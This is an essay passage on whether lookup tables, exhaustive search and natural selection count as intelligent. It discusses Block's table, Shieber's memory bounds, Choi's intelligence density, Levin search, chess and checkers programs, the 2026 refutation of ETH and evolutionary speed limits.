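### Compression

In *A computational extension to the Turing Test*, Dowe and Hajek (1997) defended a size condition in terms of compression, arguing that a machine that passes the test should also store its knowledge in compressed form. The title of their 1998 version includes the word "non-behavioural", so they openly made the concession Block wanted from Dennett.

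The case for compression is based on its connection with learning from examples, which Sanghi and Dowe (2003) also discuss in a paper about a program that takes IQ tests. Someone who has to store a million sums in very little space can only do it by finding the rule for addition. The rule then also gives the answers to sums that were never on the list, which a table of the same million sums can't do.

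However, this condition has to apply to the form in which the machine stores its replies. Suppose the programmers fill Block's table by running a compact model of Aunt Bertha on every possible input. Anyone could then describe the whole table briefly by writing down the model and adding "run this on everything". The locksmith's table can also be described in a sentence or two. Each table is large only if we count its stored entries, because if we measured it by its shortest description, it would score about as well as the program it came from.

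### Could a memorizing machine pass in this universe?

Shieber states the condition in terms of storage because the size of Block's machine grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, while the time it takes does not. On what he calls the compact conception, a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any series of remarks "without requiring storage exponential in the length of the sequence". He disputes Block's view that a Turing test can't detect the machine's size.

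Shieber's argument borrows from interactive proofs, a method in computer science by which a verifier puts random questions to a prover and accepts a tiny, known chance of error. Likewise, a judge can test a system on a random sample of the possible series of remarks. Shieber sets the pass mark at sensible replies to 75% of the sample. If a system passes with a large enough sample, the judge can be nearly certain that it can handle more than half of all possible series. The chance that a system that can handle only half would pass is less than e^(−k/16) for k tests, which is about one in 500 for 100 tests and one in 10^27 for 1,000.

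So the judge learns how the machine would handle remarks that nobody has typed. A machine that had memorized only the replies in the sample would need memory proportional to the size of the sample. To have replies ready for half of everything the judge might have typed, it would need memory that grows exponentially with the length of the test, and for a long enough test that memory would not fit in the universe.

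Shieber estimates how long a conversation a lookup table could cover if it filled the universe. He allows one bit for every cube whose sides are one Planck length, which gives 10^105 bits per cubic meter, and puts the volume of the universe at no more than 10^79 cubic meters. That makes 10^184 bits, which he rounds up to 10^200. English carries about one bit of information per character, so a table with 10^200 bits can cover about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say at ordinary speaking speed. Even if his estimate of the number of bits were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, the table would run out of room within five minutes.

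The calculations that accompany *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* refine the estimate:

| Where the machine keeps its table | Longest test it could pass |
| --- | --- |
| The whole universe, ignoring the time signals take | 36.6 seconds |
| A universe ten times older, ignoring the time signals take | 37.2 seconds |
| A store small enough for signals to go out and back during the test | about 27 seconds |
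| The same, with a stricter limit based on surface area | about 18 seconds |
| A store one mile in radius, with a terabit in each cubic centimeter | 5.6 seconds |

A universe ten times older would have a thousand times the volume, but it would let the table last only 0.6 seconds longer. This is a strong answer to Block's suggestion that a table might postpone the explosion for long enough, because a pure table can't, at least in this universe. His variant with tricks might, but then its success would depend mostly on the tricks, and McDermott's question about whether they amount to thinking would arise again.

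The weak point in Shieber's sampling argument is that the judge chooses uniformly from all possible series of verbal stimuli. If that includes everything a person could type, almost all of it is gibberish, and a very short program that always complained about silly messages would arguably reply sensibly to most of such a sample. The judge therefore has to sample from things that people might plausibly say. This restriction doesn't change Shieber's estimate, because his figure of one bit per character already assumes something like ordinary English, but it does bring back some reliance on a judge's sense of what is worth asking.

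Even with that repair, Shieber claims only to have removed Block's objection, and he allows that another argument against the test might work. If he is right, every real machine that passes a long test meets the size condition, so the condition excludes Block's imaginary machine and hardly anything else. It remains an assumption that compact storage and sensible replies are together enough for intelligence.

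### Polynomial and exponential growth

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, considers whether the difference between having a mind and lacking one might depend on how fast the resources a method needs grow with the size of the problem, n. Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if those resources grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² (polynomial growth), and inefficient if they grow like 2^n. For n = 1,000, n² is a million and 2^n has 302 digits.

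Aaronson himself uses the lookup table to answer people who think that no computer could pass the Turing test. People judge each other to be conscious after exchanging far fewer than 10^20 bits, so a finite table could cover every conversation of that length. A program with the right behavior therefore exists in the mathematical sense. Someone like the physicist Roger Penrose, who argues that human mathematicians can do what computers can't, would have to say instead that any such program needs exponential resources. Aaronson knows of no compelling evidence for that claim.

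Aaronson also describes a reply that many critics made to the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a program could pass the Turing test without understanding anything. The critics said that Searle makes us picture something simple, like a giant table, but that a compact program would be very different. To explain how it passed the test with so little memory, we would have to suppose that it represented abstract concepts and could learn and reason. If the critics are right, Aaronson writes, a program of polynomial size could be sentient because of its size, while a table with the same behavior was not. He finds this extremely interesting but is reluctant to take a position on it.

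The critics' argument supports a weaker claim than that "because". They treat small size as evidence of reasoning, since reasoning is the best explanation of how a small program could do so well. Such evidence can mislead. Block's particle simulator also avoids a combinatorial explosion, but it is smaller than the table because it contains the laws of motion, and it needs no built-in concepts.

The dividing line itself also has problems. Aaronson points out that a method taking 1.00000001^n steps would be much faster in practice than one taking n^10,000 steps, though only the second counts as efficient. Also, a table for a one-hour test has a fixed size, so growth can only be measured across a series of tables, for one hour, two hours and so on. Aaronson isn't sure it makes sense to extend the Turing test to any length, since human conversation has limits, but says that as far as it does,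 he is interested in growth. To place a particular machine in such a series, we have to know how someone would extend it to a longer test, which requires knowing how it works. Block's charge of psychologism therefore has more force here than against a simple count of memory.

### Intelligence density

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes a formula that applies directly to the table:

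intelligence density = log N ÷ C

C is the system's total description length, the length of the program and data needed to specify it. N is the number of independent outputs it can produce in response to different inputs. Choi defines independence with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Two outputs are independent if access to one barely shortens the shortest program for the other, so two wordings of the same excuse count roughly once. The density is a pure number when logarithms are to base two and C is in bits.

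His Blockhead stores one 100-word reply for each possible 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words, so it has 10,000^100, or 10^400, entries. A word from that vocabulary takes about 13 bits, so each reply takes about 1,300 bits and the whole table about 10^403 bits. The base-2 logarithm of the number of entries is also about 1,300, and dividing it by the table's size in bits gives about 10^−400.

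Choi's N is too large by his own definition. There are only 10^400 strings of 100 words, nearly all of them nonsense, so 10^400 sensible and independent replies can't exist. At the five bits per word that Shieber uses, ordinary English allows roughly 10^150 such strings. But the density formula uses the logarithm of N, so replacing 10^400 with 10^150 lowers the density by less than a factor of three, and the result depends almost entirely on the size of the tape.

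Multiplication raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Choi counts 100 outputs for the products of two single digits, but 100 is the number of inputs, and only 37 different products occur. The logarithm again reduces the effect of the error, and his figures allow some useful comparisons. The value for the brain below combines his estimate of 10^14 bits for its synapses with the 1,300 bits of a 100-word reply.

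| System | log₂ N | C in bits | Density |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic gate | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Table of one-digit products | 6.6 | 700 | 0.009 |
| Multiplication method, one-digit numbers | 6.6 | 800 | 0.008 |
| Multiplication method, 100-digit numbers | 660 | 800 | 0.8 |
| Human brain, 100-word replies | 1,300 | 10^14 | about 10^−11 |
| Blockhead, 100-word replies | 1,300 | 10^403 | about 10^−400 |

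Blockhead correctly comes last, by an enormous margin. However, a logic gate, which combines two bits into one, scores far above a human brain. For one-digit numbers, the table narrowly beats the method because there is little to memorize. A plain ratio gives small machines high scores just for being small, much as it did with Legg and Hutter's rat.

Choi knows this and bases his definition on growth rather than on the density at any one size. A system "knows" a subject, in his sense, if N grows without limit as the subject gets larger while C stays fixed. The multiplication method meets this condition, since the same 800 bits work for numbers of any length, provided there is enough scratch paper. Blank paper doesn't count toward C, but anything written on it beforehand does, so Blockhead's tape counts. The logic gate fails because its task never gets any larger. A series of adding circuits,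 each built for longer numbers than the last, also fails, because every extension needs more hardware. Those circuits are quite efficient, so the condition tests whether one fixed rule covers new cases, which isn't quite the same as testing efficiency.

The formula has no term for whether outputs are correct. Choi grants that a source of truly random strings technically satisfies his condition, since a short description yields endless independent outputs. He says that we then have to use correctness to judge whether the variety is directed at anything. This is a serious gap for an efficiency-based definition, because the numerator measures variety, whereas Yudkowsky's measures achievement. Requiring the outputs to be correct as well gives us Block's requirement of "sensible" replies with an added condition on size.

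Choi also argues that Blockhead would fail even in conversations of limited length, because it couldn't answer questions that combine subjects nobody had stored together and because it wouldn't fit in the universe. But Block stipulates that his table covers every conversation that fits into an hour, including those that mix subjects, and he never claimed that the table would fit in the universe. Choi's proof that a finite rulebook must contain a method for arithmetic doesn't apply to this table either, because it requires infinitely many possible sums and a judge can type only finitely many in an hour. Only Choi's argument about low density succeeds against the table as Block describes it.

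### A world where memory is nearly free

Block's version of the table that fits inside a human head requires matter to be infinitely divisible, so that any amount of information fits into any space. He imagines electron-sized creatures recording the tapes. In one version, the machine is the size of a person, and ever smaller creatures inside it keep lengthening the tapes so that the conversation never has to stop.

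Block thought that nothing in the physics of his time ruled this out. Shieber replies that physics now does, because the holographic principle limits the information in a region by its surface area, whatever the matter inside consists of. That rules it out in our universe, but how much information fits into a space is a question for physics, not psychology. Block can therefore suppose a world with different physics, where people with minds exactly like ours live alongside the tiny creatures. A claim about what intelligence is should hold in that world too.

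Whether the table becomes intelligent in that world depends on what we count. If a system only has to finish before its resources run out, the table passes, because they never do. It also does well if intelligence is the best use of limited resources, as Kurzweil defines it, because memory there is no longer limited. If we divide achievement by the space or energy the memory uses, the table's score rises as each bit needs less of either, and could eventually exceed a person's. But if we count bits, the table still has about 10^403 of them in Choi's example, and its density is still about 10^−400.

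Someone might accept that the table would be intelligent in a world where brute force works so well, on the ground that the laws of thought are different there. Block answers that this begs the question, because if matching strings isn't thinking in any world, plentiful memory only makes thought easier to simulate. But his answer assumes that matching strings is never thinking, which the other side denies, so neither side has persuaded the other.

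The lock example needs no strange physics. At one byte per entry, the locksmith's table is about two megabytes. No computer in 1950 had room for it, and a phone today could hold thousands of copies. The table has the same entries and works the same way as it would have in 1950. It would be odd to say that it has become more intelligent because the price of memory fell, which is a good reason not to tie intelligence to what resources cost at a given time.

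A defender of efficiency can therefore count bits regardless of how scarce they are, but must then explain, without appealing to scarcity, why using freely available storage should count against a system. Shieber, Choi, and Dowe and Hajek all give reasons that concern how the system gets its answers. A huge store suggests that each entry serves a single input, whereas a small one has to contain rules that serve many. This is a sound reason to mark the table down, and it is close to Block's own, because the number of bits matters only as evidence of how the system works internally.

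However much memory is available, the programmers still have to think of something for Aunt Bertha to say at every point where the judge might speak. The tiny creatures can only copy these replies onto tape. A definition that counts the programmers' work can therefore give the table a lower rating even in Block's world, but there is no such work to count if the table came about by accident.

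## Is exhaustive search ever intelligent?

Exhaustive search uses up trials where Block's table uses up memory, because it goes through the candidates with no guidance about which are promising.

### Searching the lock

The motor that steps through the settings of the 20-bit lock needs roughly 524,288 trials on average, which take six days at one trial per second. Each extra switch adds one bit of achievement and doubles the number of trials, so at the same speed a lock with 40 switches would take about 17,000 years.

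Now suppose the lock has a display that shows how many switches are in the right position. A tester sets every switch to zero, notes the number, and flips the first switch. If the number goes down, the tester flips that switch back while flipping the next one. Otherwise the tester leaves it and flips the next one. After testing 19 switches this way, the tester can work out the last one from the count, so the lock opens within 21 trials, and a lock with 40 switches opens within 41. The same display would save the motor no trials, because the motor moves to the next setting whatever the display shows.

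On the plain lock, a failed trial rules out one of 1,048,576 settings, whereas with the display, learning the correct position of one switch rules out half of the remaining settings.

Without the display, nobody can do better than the motor. If every setting is equally likely and the lock shows only whether it is open or shut, a clever person's order is no more likely than the motor's to reach the right setting early. Someone who picks settings at random and forgets which ones have failed does worse, needing 1,048,576 trials on average.

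This is a problem for a definition that divides bits by trials, because the ratio depends on the lock as well as the searcher. The motor scores only 0.00004 bits per trial and the tester about 1, but no method can get a better average score than the motor's on the plain lock. To judge a searcher, we have to compare it with other searchers on the same problem, or with the best that any method could do there.

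### Newell and Simon on search

Newell and Simon make the same point more generally in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They imagine a set of candidates in which the solutions are scattered at random, so no information would help anyone beat a random search. In that case, they say, no system could show more intelligence than any other, although one might have better luck. Intelligence can make a difference only if the solutions follow some pattern, and the system can detect it and change what it tries next.

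Newell and Simon give the example of the equation AX + B = CX + D. One could substitute numbers for X until one of them worked. Someone who knows algebra subtracts CX from both sides, then subtracts B, then divides by A − C. Each step leads toward the answer, so there are no alternatives to search through. Newell and Simon conclude that the amount of search a system does is not a measure of its intelligence, and that a problem is hard because solving it without intelligence would take a great deal of search. They mention that chess programs sometimes examined a million branches or more, while the strongest human players seldom examined more than a hundred.

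Newell and Simon see averting explosive search as the task of intelligence, but they admit that choosing candidates selectively usually only slows the search's growth, which is the weakness behind Block's dilemma. They also limit their account to systems whose computing resources are scarce for the problems they face. The account therefore doesn't cover a machine that could examine every branch of an exponentially growing tree at once, and it leaves open whether that machine would be intelligent.

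By this standard, exhaustive search shows no intelligence on a problem with a usable pattern, because it ignores the pattern. On the plain lock, nobody can show intelligence by how they search. But a person might look for a display and feel for loose switches, and step through the settings only after finding nothing. That person behaved intelligently in checking for a better method and in deciding to give up on one, neither of which the motor does.

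### Searching through every program

Exhaustive search can also look for methods instead of answers. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a procedure that runs all computer programs, switching between them, and tests their outputs. A program's share of the running time halves with each extra bit of its length. If a program l bits long can find and check a solution in t steps, Levin's search finds a solution within about 2^l × t steps. The factor 2^l can be enormous, but it doesn't grow with the size of the problem. Levin's search is therefore as fast as the fastest program for the problem, apart from that constant factor, even if nobody knows what that program is.

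Suppose we let each program operate the lock and read its display, and suppose the tester's method fits into 100 bits, which is very optimistic. Levin's search then takes up to 2^100, or about 10^30, times as long as the tester. For a lock with 20 switches, the motor would finish long before Levin's search. For a lock with 1,000 switches, the motor needs about 2^999 trials, while Levin's search needs only about 2^110 steps, even though it has no built-in information about what the display means. At a billion billion steps per second, it would still take about 40 million years.

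Marcus Hutter applied a similar idea to agents. His ideal agent, AIXI, gets the highest possible score on the Legg–Hutter measure, but no computer can run it. AIXItl is a version that a computer could run in principle. It first searches for proofs that programs of length up to l never overestimate the reward they will get, and keeps every program for which it finds one. At each decision it runs all of these for at most t steps each and follows the one with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well as any agent within the same limits whose estimates have such a proof. Each decision takes on the order of t × 2^l steps, on top of the initial search for proofs. For programs of 1,000 bits (125 bytes), 2^l is about 10^301.

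Hutter also found a way to reduce the constant factor. A procedure he published in 2002 solves any well-defined problem at most about five times more slowly than the fastest program that provably solves it, plus some additional time. Part of that time is a fixed delay that doesn't depend on the size of the problem but is far too long for practical use, because the procedure has to search through proofs to find the fast program. Most of the enormous computation previously needed for each answer is thus moved into this search.

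Levin's search is a counterexample to definitions of intelligence based only on how resource use grows with the size of the problem. If a problem has an efficient method, Levin's search is also efficient by that standard. Yet it proceeds mechanically, giving the next program its share of time whether similar programs came close or failed completely. A definition meant to exclude mindless search therefore has to take into account either the constant factors or how the search proceeds.

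### Was Deep Blue brute force?

Newell and Simon doubted that brute force would produce good chess. They said that nothing in the theory of the game ruled it out, but that experience with large search trees had made it look much less promising. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It used 480 chips built for chess to examine 100 to 200 million positions per second.

Chess has more than 10^40 possible positions, so Deep Blue couldn't search to the end of the game. In three minutes it typically searched about 12 half-moves (one player's turn each) ahead along every line, and further along forcing lines. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so there are about 35^12, or 3 × 10^18, sequences of 12 half-moves. The machine could examine at most about 4 × 10^10 positions in three minutes, so without any shortcuts it would have searched fewer than seven half-moves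 ahead.

Much of the difference comes from alpha-beta pruning. If a program finds that one reply to a move would capture its queen, it can reject the move without examining the other replies. It still chooses a move as good as the one a full search to the same depth would find. If it considers the best moves first, it needs to examine only about the square root of the full number of sequences, so it can look twice as far ahead. Guessing which moves are best takes some knowledge of chess. Deep Blue also evaluated the position at the end of each sequence using about 8,000 features, such as king safety, which its designers chose and adjusted with help from grandmasters.

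So Deep Blue wasn't an exhaustive searcher in the strict sense, although it relied on search far more than Kasparov did. It used a lot of structure, but people had found most of that structure and built it in. Later programs examined far fewer positions:

| Player | Positions or branches examined |
| --- | --- |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 100 to 200 million per second |
| Stockfish, in its 2018 match with AlphaZero | about 60 million per second |
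| AlphaZero, 2018 | about 60,000 per second |
| Chess network without search, 2024 | each legal move once, often about 30 per turn |
| Human grandmaster | seldom over 100 branches |

AlphaZero, from Google DeepMind, uses a neural network to choose which moves to examine, which is the selectivity that Newell and Simon recommended. It learned by playing millions of games against itself. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, it won 155 games and lost 6.

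Whether AlphaZero was a more efficient player than Stockfish depends on whether we count positions or arithmetic. AlphaZero made better choices about where to look and examined about a thousandth as many positions. But it used more arithmetic overall, because running its network on one position takes roughly three billion operations, while Stockfish's 44 processor cores had about 2,000 cycles to spend on each position.

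The network in the fourth row, which Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024, scores each legal move once and plays the best, without looking ahead. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. But the team trained it on about 15 billion evaluations by Stockfish, which a single copy of Stockfish would have needed about 24 years to produce. The network can play well with so little search because it learned from the results of Stockfish's searches.

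### Checkers and endgame tables

In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced that they had solved checkers by proving that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Dozens of computers had worked on the problem, with interruptions, since 1989. The proof took about 10^14 calculations, or roughly one for every five million of the game's approximately 5 × 10^20 positions, though people often describe it as a triumph of brute force.

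The team could skip most positions because proving that a player can always get at least a draw requires considering every move by the opponent but finding only one good answer to each. They also had tables with the correct result for every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion in all, so their search could stop as soon as it reached one of these.

Chess players use similar tables for endgames. To build one, programmers start from every checkmate possible with a given set of pieces and work backward. They mark a position as won if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. They repeat this until they can mark no more positions, and the rest are draws. This exhaustive search produces a lookup table, so the program that later plays the endgame doesn't need to search.

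The tables for up to seven pieces cover about 424 trillion positions and include wins that take more than 500 moves. They are the closest anyone has come to building Block's table, though they cover only a small part of one game. In the late 1970s the grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win with a queen against a rook played by a computer with a complete table for that ending. The position was a theoretical win, but the computer's defense was so difficult and unfamiliar that he failed to win within the 50 moves allowed. He studied the ending, tried again, and won on the fiftieth move.

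The table finds a perfect move with a few lookups, so it is the most efficient player possible if we count only the work done per move. It is among the least efficient if we also count the computation used to build it, at least until people have used it in enough games to make the construction work per game small. A widely used compressed version takes up about 18 terabytes, or less than half a bit per position, because neighboring positions often have the same result. The regularities of the game therefore make the table compressible, even though it was built without any chess strategy.

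### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

For the plain lock, we can prove that no method beats trying the settings one by one, because each trial reveals only whether the lock is open. Most real problems come with a description of what a solution must satisfy, and a searcher may be able to infer something from it. This makes it much harder to prove that no method beats exhaustive search.

The standard example is 3-SAT. In terms of the lock, the maker publishes a list of conditions, such as "switch 3 is up, or switch 7 is down, or switch 12 is up". Each condition mentions three switches, and any setting that meets them all opens the lock. The problem is to decide whether such a setting exists. With n switches there are 2^n settings to try, but each condition rules out an eighth of them, and a failed attempt shows which conditions it broke. Computer scientists have used these facts to prove that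 far fewer than 2^n steps are enough. By 2011 the best bound was about 1.308^n, which still grows exponentially but for 100 switches is 5 × 10^11 instead of 10^30.

The computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that no method could avoid this kind of growth. Under their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), there is a constant c greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. A stronger version, SETH, is close to the claim that brute force is the best possible method. Under SETH, the best achievable exponent approaches n as each condition is allowed to mention more switches.

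Both hypotheses are false. The theorists who write the Computational Complexity blog, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, explain the algorithm that OpenAI announced in October 2026. Its running time is

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n ÷ √log n)

where m is the number of conditions, and the O's stand for constant factors. The first part is a fixed power of the problem's size. In the second, √log n grows without limit and eventually outgrows log log n, so the exponent falls below cn for every positive c once n is large enough. The algorithm works for conditions of any fixed length and even counts the solutions. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes ETH independently, with a core algorithm that an AI model found without human input. In late November, Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor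 and Rafael Pass, who used ChatGPT extensively but credit the main ideas to themselves.

Researchers had believed ETH largely because nobody had managed to break it. Fortnow and Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes notes written two years earlier on why people believe in such limits. The first reason given for each limit is that many people have tried and failed to find a faster algorithm, which the notes describe as worth mentioning but "not mathematical evidence". Matrix multiplication shows the risk of relying on this reason. The obvious method takes about n³ operations for n-by-n matrices, but Fortnow and Gasarch's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) lists a series of improvements that lowered the exponent from 3 to 2.807 in 1969, to 2.376 in 1990 and to 2.371177 in August 2026, a record that lasted about two months.

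### What the refutation leaves standing

The improvement over exponential growth is very slight. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, point out that it doesn't refute an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (1990). Under this hypothesis, no algorithm for 3-SAT can reduce the exponent to a smaller power of n, such as n^0.99. They prove that many results derived from ETH still follow from this weaker assumption, with slightly weaker bounds.

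The refutation also gives no faster method for the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of n cities and still takes about 2^n steps. Translating the problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) extends the result to any problem for which a nondeterministic Turing machine can guess a solution and check it in t steps. The number of steps needed to solve such a problem grows more slowly than 2^(ct) for any positive c. Because t includes the time for checking, this is faster than trying all 2^n candidates of n binary digits only if checking a candidate takes hardly longer than reading it.

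No one knows whether 3-SAT and thousands of equivalent problems have algorithms whose running time is at most a fixed power of the problem's size. This is the P versus NP problem. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. No known method is much faster than checking every group of 300. Proving that P and NP differ would require showing that every possible efficient algorithm fails, including those nobody has thought of. The journal article *SAT Requires Exhaustive Search* claimed to have done this, but *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* (Allender and Williams, 2025) argued that it relied on an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms.

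The claim that nothing beats brute force is a theorem for the plain lock, but for the Facebook problem it means only that no known method does better.

### Better growth and better search

OpenAI's and Anthropic's new algorithms don't help anyone solve an actual 3-SAT problem. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best bound tries every setting of the variables on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses (the conditions), so it is a brute-force search on every input that could fit into a computer's memory. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved Anthropic's algorithm. Even then, in a favorable case with as many clauses as variables, it would overtake the best earlier algorithms only at about 2^420 clauses, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms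 in the observable universe.

Programs that take exponential time in the worst case still solve large practical problems. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, notes that people routinely use 3-SAT solvers in computer security and theorem proving. People have also found the exact shortest tour for a traveling salesman problem with 85,900 cities, and a tour of 1.9 million cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest. This is consistent with theorems about the worst case, because the problems people want to solve often have more structure than the worst ones.

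The leading method for such solvers is conflict-driven clause learning. The solver sets some switches, works out what follows, and continues until a condition fails. It then identifies which earlier choices caused the failure and adds a condition that forbids that combination. A single failure can rule out a huge number of settings the solver hasn't tried, much as a reading of the display does for the tester. Fortnow and Gasarch predict in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new algorithm will beat this method in practice.

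A definition of intelligence based only on how the number of steps grows with problem size would rank OpenAI's algorithm above these solvers, even though the algorithm does what the motor does on every input anyone could give it. Levin's search caused the same problem. It works better to compare how many steps different methods take on the same problems, at sizes that occur in practice.

That also affects what we compare a searcher with. Ideally we would use the best possible method, but for most problems nobody knows what that is. If we use the best known method instead, a searcher's score depends on other people's discoveries. A 3-SAT program that matched the best proven bound in September 2026 would have dropped in the ranking a month later, even if its code hadn't changed. Comparing two searchers directly avoids this problem. It gives only a ranking, but that is enough to place the tester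 above the motor on the lock with the display and level with it on the lock without one.

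## Is natural selection an unintelligent process that produces intelligent designs?

Natural selection requires only that organisms make copies of themselves, that the copies sometimes differ, and that some differences affect how many copies they make in turn. If genes for slightly faster legs help rabbits escape from foxes, those genes become more common among rabbits, without anyone having to compare designs or know what legs are for.

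Natural selection has no foresight. In the human retina, the nerves lie in front of the light-sensitive cells and pass back through them to reach the brain, which leaves a blind spot. Yudkowsky discusses this example in *An Alien God* (2007) and notes that other animals evolved retinas that face the right way. An engineer could turn the cells around and reroute the nerves at the same time. A mutation that turned only the cells would blind the animal, which would leave few descendants, even if one more mutation could complete the improvement. As a rule, each change has to be helpful, or at least harmless, when it first appears.

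### Selection on the lock

We can compare selection with the tester and the motor on the 20-bit lock with a display, which shows how many switches are in the right position. Suppose ten switches start out wrong, which is the average for a random setting. Someone flips one switch at random, keeps the change unless the count goes down, and repeats. At first, half of all flips help, so the first improvement takes two trials on average. When only one switch is still wrong, one flip in 20 helps, so the last improvement takes an average of 20 trials. The whole process takes an average of 20 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10), or about 59 trials.

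| Method | 20 switches, display | 40 switches, display | 20 switches, no display |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester | at most 21 | at most 41 | 524,288 on average |
| Random changes, kept unless worse | about 59 | about 144 | about 1.1 million |
| Motor | 524,288 on average | about 5.5 × 10^11 | 524,288 on average |

With the display, random change plus selection is much closer in speed to the tester than to the motor. It takes about three times as long as the tester because its only record of past trials is the current setting, so it flips many switches more than once.

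Without the display, every shut setting is as good as every other. The process then keeps every change and moves at random. It takes about twice as long as the motor because it often returns to settings that have already failed. So selection has an advantage over brute force only if partial success brings some benefit. In biology it often does. A patch of light-sensitive skin is useful without a lens, and adding a crude lens helps even before it can focus.

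### How fast an improvement spreads

On the lock, every improvement survives. A real population loses most of its improvements, because a new mutation starts in a single individual, who may die young through bad luck. Yudkowsky's essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007) gives two standard formulas from population genetics. If carriers of a mutation have 1 + s times as many offspring as everyone else, in a population of N, then

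chance that the mutation spreads to everyone ≈ 2s

number of generations it takes ≈ 2 ln N ÷ s

A mutation with a 3% advantage, which is a large advantage, therefore has a 6% chance of spreading. If it spreads, it takes about 768 generations in a population of 100,000 and 875 in a population of 500,000. A mutation with a 1% advantage takes 2,763 generations to spread through a population of a million.

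A successful mutation can take even longer to appear than to spread. If a given DNA base has a 1 in 100 million chance of being miscopied each generation, a population of a million produces a particular mutation about once in 100 generations. Since only 6% of these mutations spread, a successful one takes about 1,700 generations on average to appear, and then another 921 to reach everyone. Together, these take roughly 65,000 years in a species with a generation of 25 years. In the comments under *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky describes his figures as averages, not limits, but says he would be very surprised if evolution went ten times faster or slower.

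Parts that depend on one another take even longer to evolve. Suppose gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to animals that also have gene A. If 1% of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05%, so B has a 0.1% chance of spreading. In practice, A has to become common first. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a programmer, who can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

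### Why the speed limits disagree

Many genes can spread at the same time, so these figures don't show how fast a whole species can improve. In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane addressed that question by calculating how many deaths selection requires. A gene replaces its rival only if carriers of the rival die, or fail to breed, more often. A weaker advantage causes fewer deaths per generation but takes more generations, and the two effects cancel out. In the simplest case, total deaths equal ln(1/p) times the size of the population, where p is the share of the population that carries the spreading gene at the start. For a gene that starts in one individual out of 100,000, the total is 11.5 times the population. Haldane took 30 times the population as typical for species with two copies of each gene. If a species can lose a tenth of each generation to this selection, it can replace one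 gene every 300 generations.

In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) defends a limit, which he first published in 1995, on how fast evolution can add information to a species. He measures information in an organism's body and behavior, not in its DNA. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and later all have blue, the species has gained one bit. If couples have n offspring on average and two must survive to keep the population steady, the limit is about log₂(n/2) bits per generation, or one bit for four offspring and three bits for 16. All the traits of the species share this amount, so he expects the brain to gain less than one bit per generation. The limit applies only to long-run averages, so a species can exceed it for a short time. For example, if moles had lost their eyes but kept the genes for them, their descendants could regain eyes quickly.

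The physicist David MacKay got a very different result in 1999. His model genome has G positions, each good or bad, and an organism's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in each generation and the fitter half survives. If children differ from their parents only by mutation, the population gains at most about one bit per generation. If children combine the genes of two parents, it gains on the order of √G bits, which is 10,000 for a genome of 10^8 bits.

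The square root arises because the number of good positions typically varies among random genomes by an amount proportional to √G, and removing the worse half raises the average by a similar amount. Sex then restores the variation, because one child may get the good positions of both parents while another gets the bad ones. Without sex, children are near copies of their parents, so new variation comes only from mutations, most of which are harmful once the genome is fairly good.

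In MacKay's model, a single death can also remove thousands of bad positions, whereas Haldane counted the deaths for each gene separately. Yudkowsky made the same mistake in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). He assumed that removing each harmful mutation requires one death and concluded that mammals could maintain at most 10^8 useful bases, or 25 megabytes, against copying errors. His simulation contradicted this, and he added a note advising readers not to cite the calculation. Organisms with more harmful mutations than average are more likely to die, so each death can remove several (LessWrong Wiki).

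MacKay's bits also differ from bits of optimization power. In the first generation, a genome of 10^8 bits gains about 4,000 good positions. But about one random genome in five is as good as the new average, so the gain is worth only slightly more than two bits of optimization power. Later gains are worth far more, because genomes that good are extremely rare among random ones. The population reaches the perfect genome, worth all 10^8 bits, after a number of generations proportional to √G, so the average gain per generation is still on the order of √G by either measure.

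Worden's main objection is that fitness is more like a product than a sum, because a chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if one enzyme fails. That alone doesn't refute MacKay, whose model depends only on how organisms rank in fitness. If each good position multiplied fitness by 1.01, the organism with the most good positions would still come first. The objection is much stronger for parts that are useless unless they fit together, such as nerve cells that have to connect to the right partners. A position is then neither good nor bad by itself, so there is no reason to expect gains of √G.

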